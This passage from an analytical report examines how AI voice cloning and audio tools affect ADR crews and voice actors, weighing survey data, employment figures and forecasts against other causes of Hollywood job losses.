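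Unlike actors, who can often refuse to have a new line generated in their voices, sound crews can't refuse a tool, and they get no fee when it replaces their hours. In a dispute, an arbitrator can award crews money, as under the actors' contract, but can't restrict an AI system or its output.

The actors' rule helps ADR crews indirectly. If an actress refuses to let a producer clone her voice for a new plot line, the producer has to book a session, and the supervisor and mixer get the work. The rule doesn't protect sessions that noise reduction makes unnecessary.

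### What the guild has asked for since

The Editors Guild wants members to report each AI tool the first time they use it on a project, and to describe any "scope creep", meaning work that another department would normally do. It says the reports will help it prepare for negotiations. According to its *Contract 2027*, the guild held two forums for sound, music and Foley (recorded sound effects) members in September and October 2026, and Klimek co-chairs its AI committee. Four of the 16 negotiating committee members are sound editors, and none is listed as a mixer. *Contract 2027* lists no AI demands yet.

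In April 2026 a delegation lobbied California legislators for a separate post-production tax incentive worth $100 million a year, according to CineMontage (2026). The incentive would bring work to California's sound houses, but it wouldn't change how many hours of ADR each film needs.

Hannan wants IATSE to demand in 2027 the kind of minimum staffing rule that the writers' union won in 2023. The rule could require every film above a certain budget to hire a dialogue editor and an ADR supervisor. Crew members are paid for time worked, so the rule would also have to set a minimum number of weeks, and producers would be paying for time that the software had made unnecessary.

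Avid, which makes the editing program Media Composer, is also talking to the guild. Its vice president Guillaume Aubuchon told Giardina that the company doesn't want AI to replace jobs and that the two sides are looking for "that line".

In October 2026 IATSE hired Jillian Arnold, who had chaired its AI subcommittee in the 2024 talks, as its first officer for technology and labour, according to The Hollywood Reporter's *IATSE’s First Tech Czar Wants Crew Members Involved* (2026). On 4 December IATSE (2026) announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation to study how AI affects members' jobs, crafts and working conditions.

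The partners may be able to get better evidence than members' impressions. When a payroll company is the main employer on a film, the 2024 agreement requires it to name the film and the job classifications it paid when it reports to the industry's pension and health plans. Contributions to the plans have long been calculated partly by the hour. If the plans' records separate ADR mixers from other sound staff, researchers could compare ADR hours on similar films before and after cleaning tools improved.

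## What has happened to voice actors' jobs and pay

Unions, studios and pension plans could count the sessions voice actors work, but they don't seem to have published a count, so most of the evidence comes from the actors' own reports.

### Lost work in the NAVA surveys

In an early 2026 survey by NAVA, the American voice actors' association, 21 per cent of respondents said they had knowingly lost work to AI voices. The share was nearly 15 per cent in its early 2025 survey (NAVA, 2025). The 2026 figure comes from *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (NAVA, 2026), a press release whose headline still gives the previous year's figure.

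Both surveys were fairly large. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2025) drew 1,305 responses between 5 and 21 February 2025, and NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026) drew 1,379 between 22 January and 22 February 2026. If these had been random samples of voice actors, the standard error of the difference between them, which is the typical size of a gap produced by luck alone, would be

√(0.21 × 0.79 / 1,379 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 1,305) ≈ 0.015

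The actual gap of 0.06 is four times that, so luck is a poor explanation for it.

NAVA's samples weren't random. It recruited people through social media, voice-over groups on Facebook and its own contact list of about 4,000 names. Actors angry about AI are probably more likely to answer, which would push the figure up. Actors who have left the profession are less likely to see the survey, which would push it down. The rise is more trustworthy than the level, because the same biases probably affected both years.

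It also isn't clear what period the 21 per cent covers. NAVA's release refers to actors who "have knowingly lost work", which suggests at any time. BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026), a summary of NAVA's lobbying campaign, says "in the past year" and gives 14 per cent for the year before. If the figure covers any time, about six more actors in every hundred lost work to AI for the first time between the two surveys. If it covers only the past year, 21 in every hundred lost work to AI within those twelve months. The first, milder reading is safer because the release comes from NAVA itself.

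The word "knowingly" also matters because actors can't always tell whether they lost work to a synthetic voice. Some of those who lost work told NAVA that clients had said outright that a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper. Others said that clients had stopped sending work with little or no notice, or that they had heard a synthetic version of their own voice in use. An actor whose client stops sending work can only guess why, since the client may have hired someone else or run out of money. Actors also have no way of knowing about jobs they were never considered for because the client used software from the start.

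A yes-or-no question also can't measure how much work an actor lost. An actor who lost one telephone menu recording counts the same as one who lost a ten-year client.

### Falling income in Britain

Voiceovers.co.uk, a British company that supplies voice-over artists, surveys the artists who subscribe to it about their income. In December 2024, 75.8 per cent said their revenue had fallen over the past 12 months and 13.1 per cent said it had risen (*State of the Industry Report 2024*, 2025). In *State of the Industry Report 2025*, 65 per cent reported a fall and nearly 25 per cent a rise, which the company calls a modest improvement.

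The sample is probably very small. Every percentage in the 2024 answers on revenue matches a whole number of people out of 99 (39/99 is 39.4 per cent, 36/99 is 36.4 and 1/99 is 1.0), so about 99 people seem to have answered. If a similar number answered the next year, chance could produce a change of about 13 points either way, which is more than the drop from 75.8 to 65 per cent. The rise in the share earning more is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

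Even if the improvement is real, it means fewer people's incomes were falling, and from a lower starting point. In both years, more than half of respondents reported a fall.

The share of artists who get over 95 per cent of their income from voice-over fell over three surveys, from 40 per cent in 2023 to 34 per cent in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025. Artists seem to be adding other work rather than leaving, since only about 4 per cent in the latest survey planned to leave or wind down, compared with 7 per cent a year before.

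The survey had no question about what caused the lost income, but one result hints that AI is involved. Of artists with a neutral accent, 61 per cent thought the industry was unhealthy, against 50 per cent of those with a regional or other accent. That fits the complaint in Synthesia's report that cloning software drifts towards generic American or British speech, because such software would compete first with people who already sound neutral. The evidence is weak, though, because the gap is 11 points in a small sample and the question was about the industry's health, not the artist's own pay. Asked about AI, 55 per cent said their main worry was the contraction of the creative industries as a whole.

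A British report from January 2026 combined surveys carried out between 2023 and 2025 by Equity and four organisations for musicians, authors, illustrators and photographers. According to The Stage, the surveys point to job losses and falling incomes directly due to generative AI. Illustrators' losses are weak evidence about voice actors, though, because clients who want a cheap picture face different choices from those who want a convincing performance.

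### Freelance marketplaces

Economists have measured what generative AI did to freelance writing, coding and illustration, but there doesn't seem to be a similar study of voice-over. The method would transfer easily. Researchers count job posts in a category that AI can do, before and after the tools arrive, and compare the change with a category that AI can't do. In simplified form, the effect is

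(exposed posts after / exposed posts before) ÷ (comparison posts after / comparison posts before) − 1

Suppose writing jobs on a site fell from 1,000 a week to 711, while manual jobs fell from 1,000 to 900 because the whole economy was slowing. The effect of AI is then 0.711 / 0.9 − 1, or −21 per cent. A simple before-and-after count would give −29 per cent because it includes the effect of the slowdown.

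The job numbers in the example are invented, but the 21 per cent is a real result. The literature review in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Demirci and colleagues found that posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent relative to more manual work, and posts for image creation by 17 per cent. It also reports that demand for short jobs fell the most and that some freelancers left the platform.

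*From Producing to Validating* (2026), a paper on how freelancers use AI, cites research in which people in occupations more exposed to AI lost contracts and earnings, and top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest. The two papers may be describing the same study, so their findings shouldn't count as independent.

Much online voice-over is also short, cheap and sold to strangers, so these results give reason to expect losses there, though they don't measure them. Clients could replace freelance writers as soon as chatbots could produce a passable paragraph. Buyers of narration may have waited for better software, because audiences notice a flat reading more easily than a flat sentence.

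A site such as Fiverr would have the records to settle whether cloned voices have reduced voice actors' work and pay. Researchers could compare job posts for narration with those for live announcing or on-camera presenting, starting before cheap cloned voices went on sale. They would also need the price of each job, because fees could fall even if the number of posts stayed the same.

### Which kinds of voice work are losing jobs

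In *NAVA President Tim Friedlander on the Future of Voice Acting* (Fox, 2026), Friedlander expects AI to take entry-level work such as compliance training, onboarding videos and instructional narration. He thinks voice actors in animation, games and film will be much harder to replace because that work depends on emotion. He also says that clients are "actively seeking out humans", which is hard to reconcile with the rise in NAVA's own survey unless the two concern different kinds of client.

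The table sorts the main kinds of voice work by the evidence for losses to AI.

| Kind of work | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Corporate and instructional narration | Probably the source of many of the losses that actors report, but nobody has measured how much work has gone |
| Narration for online videos | Individual cases |
| Audiobooks | Feared, with no count of lost work |
| Commercials | No measurement |
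| Games | Individual cases |
| Animation | Feared, with no count of lost work |
| Dubbing | Individual German actors lost parts over Netflix's AI terms, and other actors took them |
| Film ADR | A few sound workers' impressions |

*AI“偷”走我的声音* (赖 and 张, 2026) gives the most detailed individual case, based on an interview with Shen Anyu, a 31-year-old in China who narrates film summaries and science videos. His rate rose from two or three yuan per hundred characters around 2020 to about ten. In November 2023 a friend sent him a video with narration he had never recorded, in a voice very like his own. More such videos followed, some on well-known accounts. His parents assumed he was doing well, but his orders had collapsed.

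Shen is in a chat group with more than 400 voice actors who face the same problem, so his case is probably not rare. But the article doesn't give his income before and after his voice was copied, and the copies weren't his only competition, since clients could also have switched to a generic voice. He has decided to sue a platform that offers a voice model that sounds very like him, and a court might require better evidence of what he lost.

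*V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study that classifies harms from synthetic voices, describes an actor who found AI-made "pick-ups" in the released version of a well-known game. Pick-ups are lines that an actor would normally return to record after the main sessions, much like ADR in film. The researchers found job losses only among voice actors and celebrities, but a collection of incidents can't show how common each kind of harm is.

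The evidence on animation and audiobooks mostly shows people trying to prevent losses. *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* (Knapp, 2026) reports that more than 900 people in Britain signed an open letter in June 2026 against AI clauses in child voice actors' contracts. Long-running cartoons have to recast child characters when the actors' voices change, and a clone of the first child's voice could remove those later jobs. The fear is reasonable, but the letter isn't evidence that any of these jobs have been lost.

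SAG-AFTRA's *Attention All Members Who Do Audiobook Narration Work* announces a "No Contract, No Work" order against companies that want to make or license copies of audiobook narrators' voices. The order doesn't show whether narrators have lost work, because a union would issue one before losses as well as after.

### Hollywood lost jobs for other reasons

Film and television employment has fallen sharply, but the totals alone don't show whether AI contributed. US employment in film and video production fell 36 per cent from its peak of 289,000 in October 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hannan gives a fall of "over 35%" for the same months directly after a figure for Los Angeles County, so it looks local, but it matches the national fall. For the county, The Washington Times (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, gives about 142,000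 film and sound recording jobs in 2022 and around 100,000 by late 2024, a fall of 30 per cent.

The size of the national fall depends on the months compared. October 2022 was the peak of the recovery from the pandemic. Over the ten years to February 2026, the fall is 21 per cent. February was also unusually low, with 15,000 fewer jobs than January, and its figure is preliminary. From the peak to January, the fall is 31 per cent.

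ChatGPT came out a month after the peak, so almost any chart of these jobs appears to show AI destroying them. There are better explanations:

- The strikes. Writers and actors stopped work for much of 2023. CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024), a forecast of AI's effect on entertainment jobs, notes that commissions of new American films and programmes fell below the level of the pandemic shutdown. But strikes should have a temporary effect, and in December 2024, more than a year after the actors went back, production employment was still only 200,600.
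- Fewer films and series. Producers shot 157 scripted projects in Los Angeles in 2024 compared with 228 in 2022, according to TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024*. Streaming companies had spent heavily on new programmes to attract subscribers, and cut their budgets when the subscriptions didn't cover the cost.
- Mergers and production abroad. Axios (2026) lists both among the causes, along with companies pulling back from a burst of hiring after the pandemic. Work hasn't simply moved from Los Angeles to New York, because New York has also lost a quarter of its film jobs, according to Gioino (2026), in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*.

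The number of location shoot days in Los Angeles provides a rough check on the job figures. It fell from 36,792 in 2022 to 23,480 in 2024 and 19,694 in 2025, according to The Washington Times and FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* (2026). Between 2022 and 2024, shoot days fell by 36 per cent and jobs by 30 per cent, so the number of jobs per shoot day rose from about 3.9 to 4.3.

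Jobs per shoot day went up, probably because offices and post-production houses shrink more slowly than shooting does. If software had been replacing large numbers of people on the remaining productions, the figure should have gone down. The comparison leaves out filming on studio stages, but it suggests that the shortage of productions is enough to explain most of the lost jobs.

The timing is also evidence against AI being the main cause. In the national series, 88,400 of the 103,800 jobs lost by February 2026 had already gone by December 2024. The other 15 per cent went during 2025 and early 2026, when AI voices and video were improving quickly.

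There could still have been serious losses among voice actors, because the employment totals are too coarse to show them. If AI had eliminated 1,000 full-time voice jobs in American films, the loss would be about 0.3 per cent of the 2022 peak, and the total sometimes changes by 15,000 in a month. The total also omits many voice actors. CVL Economics explains that the federal survey of employers leaves out the self-employed, who do about 29 per cent of the work in arts, design, entertainment and media, compared with about 7 per cent across the economy.

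### The disagreement over AI and creative jobs

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) concludes that AI isn't responsible for the fall in California's creative employment, which lost about 114,000 jobs between late 2022 and 2025. Patrick Adler and Taner Osman, who did the research, used a method called shift-share analysis. It splits the change in an industry's jobs in one state into three parts:

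change = E × g + E × (i − g) + E × (r − i)

E is the number of jobs at the start, g is the growth of all jobs nationally, i is the national growth of that industry and r is its growth in the state. Take a state with 1,000 film jobs. If all US jobs grow by 4 per cent, film jobs nationally fall by 20 per cent and the state's film jobs fall by 30 per cent, the three parts are

40 − 240 − 100 = −300

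The state loses 300 jobs, 100 of them because of its own conditions. Adler and Osman attribute half of California's losses, 57,000 jobs, to conditions in the state, such as high housing and business costs.

This alone doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because if AI removed the same share of film jobs in every state, the whole effect would be counted as part of the national industry trend. Adler and Osman therefore rely more on a second comparison. They took three published ratings of how much of each occupation's work AI can do and found that the quarter of creative jobs most exposed to AI had grown faster than the rest of the economy. Writers, artists and software developers gained jobs, while actors and dancers, whom the researchers consider much less exposed, lost them.

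The comparison may well lead to the wrong conclusion about voice actors. One of the ratings measures what large language models can do, and the other two date from 2021 and 2023. None seems designed to measure whether software can speak a line in a convincing voice. If AI did take work from voice actors, the losses would be in an occupation rated as unexposed and would count as evidence against AI being the cause. Adler and Osman also interviewed more than 20 people in post-production, visual effects, animation, motion graphics and software, but their list of fields doesn't include voice acting. Their job counts come from unemployment insurance records, which miss most freelancers.

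In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026), Joseph Politano counts more than 200,000 American jobs lost in creative industries over four years, about half of them in film and sound recording. He thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital part of the arts is shrinking while live entertainment grows. But he also names Hollywood mergers, production moving abroad and audiences moving to social media as possible causes, and these could produce the same split.

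His best point is that the evidence is so poor because media companies keep quiet about their use of AI, both to avoid a public backlash and to protect their copyrights. A producer who uses a synthetic voice for a shopkeeper's two lines has no reason to announce it.

Adler and Osman have the stronger case on total employment because they tested their explanation against the distribution of job losses, which Politano mostly did not do. Neither side has measured voice work.

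### A comparison that could isolate AI

To measure how AI voices affect hiring, researchers would have to compare similar productions that differ only in whether they can use them. Comparing studios that use AI voices with studios that don't would be misleading, because a studio short of money might both buy AI voices and hire fewer people.

The Hollywood studio contract's consent rule for cloned dubs offers a cleaner test of whether clones take work from dubbing actors, because it applies only to films whose main shoot begins on or after 1 July 2027. Films that start shooting that May and that August should otherwise be much alike. If the later films hire noticeably more dubbing actors, clones were taking work from them. Some producers might bring a shoot forward to avoid the rule, so it would be sensible to leave out films that start in the last few weeks of June.

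SAG-AFTRA could also compare earnings from voice work with earnings on camera. Employers contribute a percentage of each performer's pay to its benefit plans, so the plans should have records of what performers earned in cartoons, games, commercials and audiobooks, as well as on camera. If voice earnings fell relative to on-camera earnings in the same years, the general downturn couldn't explain the difference. Game earnings would need careful interpretation because the strike of 2024 and 2025 also reduced them.

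### What the forecasters predicted

In January 2024, CVL Economics predicted that AI would "disrupt" about 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026. About 118,500 of these were in film, television and animation, or 21.4 per cent of the jobs there. The forecast combined estimates of which tasks AI could do with the expectations of 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries. CVL surveyed them between 17 November and 22 December 2023, just after the actors' strike ended.

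Politano counts more than 100,000 lost jobs in film and television over four years, but this doesn't confirm the forecast. His four years start more than a year before the forecast, and most of the losses had other causes. "Disrupted" also covers jobs that employers merge or change, not only jobs that disappear, so employment totals can't be used to check the forecast.

Three-quarters of the survey's respondents said generative AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division, yet only a quarter of firms had an AI programme in place. Some staff may have used the tools informally, but it is more likely that many respondents were describing what they expected or had heard about.

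The survey's predictions about sound are easier to check. Of those surveyed, 44 per cent expected AI to produce convincing foreign-language dubbing for film or television within three years, by December 2026. Viewers mocked Amazon's AI dubs as emotionless and Amazon withdrew some of them, which suggests the prediction was premature about the acting. About a third of the film and television executives predicted that sound editors would lose jobs, and about a third predicted the same for re-recording mixers. No published count shows that AI has displaced a third of either group, but the executives were only identifying jobs they thought vulnerable.

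CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, predicted that creators in film and television would lose over 20 per cent of their income by 2028, according to heise online's *AI study*. These societies mainly represent writers, directors and composers, so the forecast doesn't cover most voice actors.

Otis College's annual report (2026) found that creative jobs in California fell by 2.9 per cent in a year while wages rose sharply. This may not mean that anyone got a rise, because average pay also goes up when lower-paid workers lose their jobs. If two people earn $50,000 and two earn $100,000, the average is $75,000. If one of the lower-paid workers loses their job, the average rises to about $83,000. Adler and Osman believe that California is losing lower-paid creative jobs in particular, so this probably explains some of the rise in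 wages.

### Who earns money from licensed voices

Some people now earn money from copies of their voices. ElevenLabs' *We crossed $1M in Voice Library Payouts* reported in 2024 that the company had paid its first million dollars to people who let its customers use their voices. According to ElevenLabs, the total reached $11 million in November 2025 and more than $22 million six months later, shared among over 10,400 people.

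The 10,400 people who have contributed voices to ElevenLabs have earned an average of about $2,100 each since the scheme began. In the latest six months the average was about $1,060, which is less than the $1,283 that a film actor on the union minimum earns in one day. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a film actor has to find that day's work and a licensed voice earns money while its owner does something else. Many of the 10,400 may not be voice actors, because the company lets anyone contribute a voice.

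The money is probably very unevenly spread, because customers tend to gather around a few popular voices. Suppose earnings fell in proportion to rank, so that the second most popular voice earned half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The voice at rank r would then earn

$22,000,000 / (9.83 × r)

where 9.83 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,400. The top voice would have earned about $2.2 million and the top hundred would have taken just over half of all the money. The voice in the middle, at rank 5,200, would have earned about $430. Only about one person in ten would have earned more than the average. This pattern is an assumption, but it is common where customers choose from a long list, and a real list could be more or less lopsided.

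SAG-AFTRA's agreement with Narrativ, a platform for audio advertisements, lets performers set their own price and approve each use, though setting a price earns them little without buyers. According to BriefGlance, nearly a third of the voice actors NAVA surveyed had been asked to license their voices for AI, often for a single payment. Shen turned down such an offer after his wife warned him that he would be cutting off his own way back. A one-off fee is worst for actors like him who still sell new recordings, because each later use of the clone may replace a job they could have done.

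Voice actors' interest in licensing their voices depends heavily on the terms. In NAVA's 2025 survey, 60 per cent were open to a synthetic version of their voice if it was made ethically. In the British surveys, the share interested in cloning as a source of passive income fell from about 10 per cent in 2024 to 3 per cent in 2025, while the share who wanted nothing to do with cloning rose from 13 to 28 per cent. About 38 per cent would still consider it with proper controls. With so few respondents, the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the rise in refusals probably isn't.
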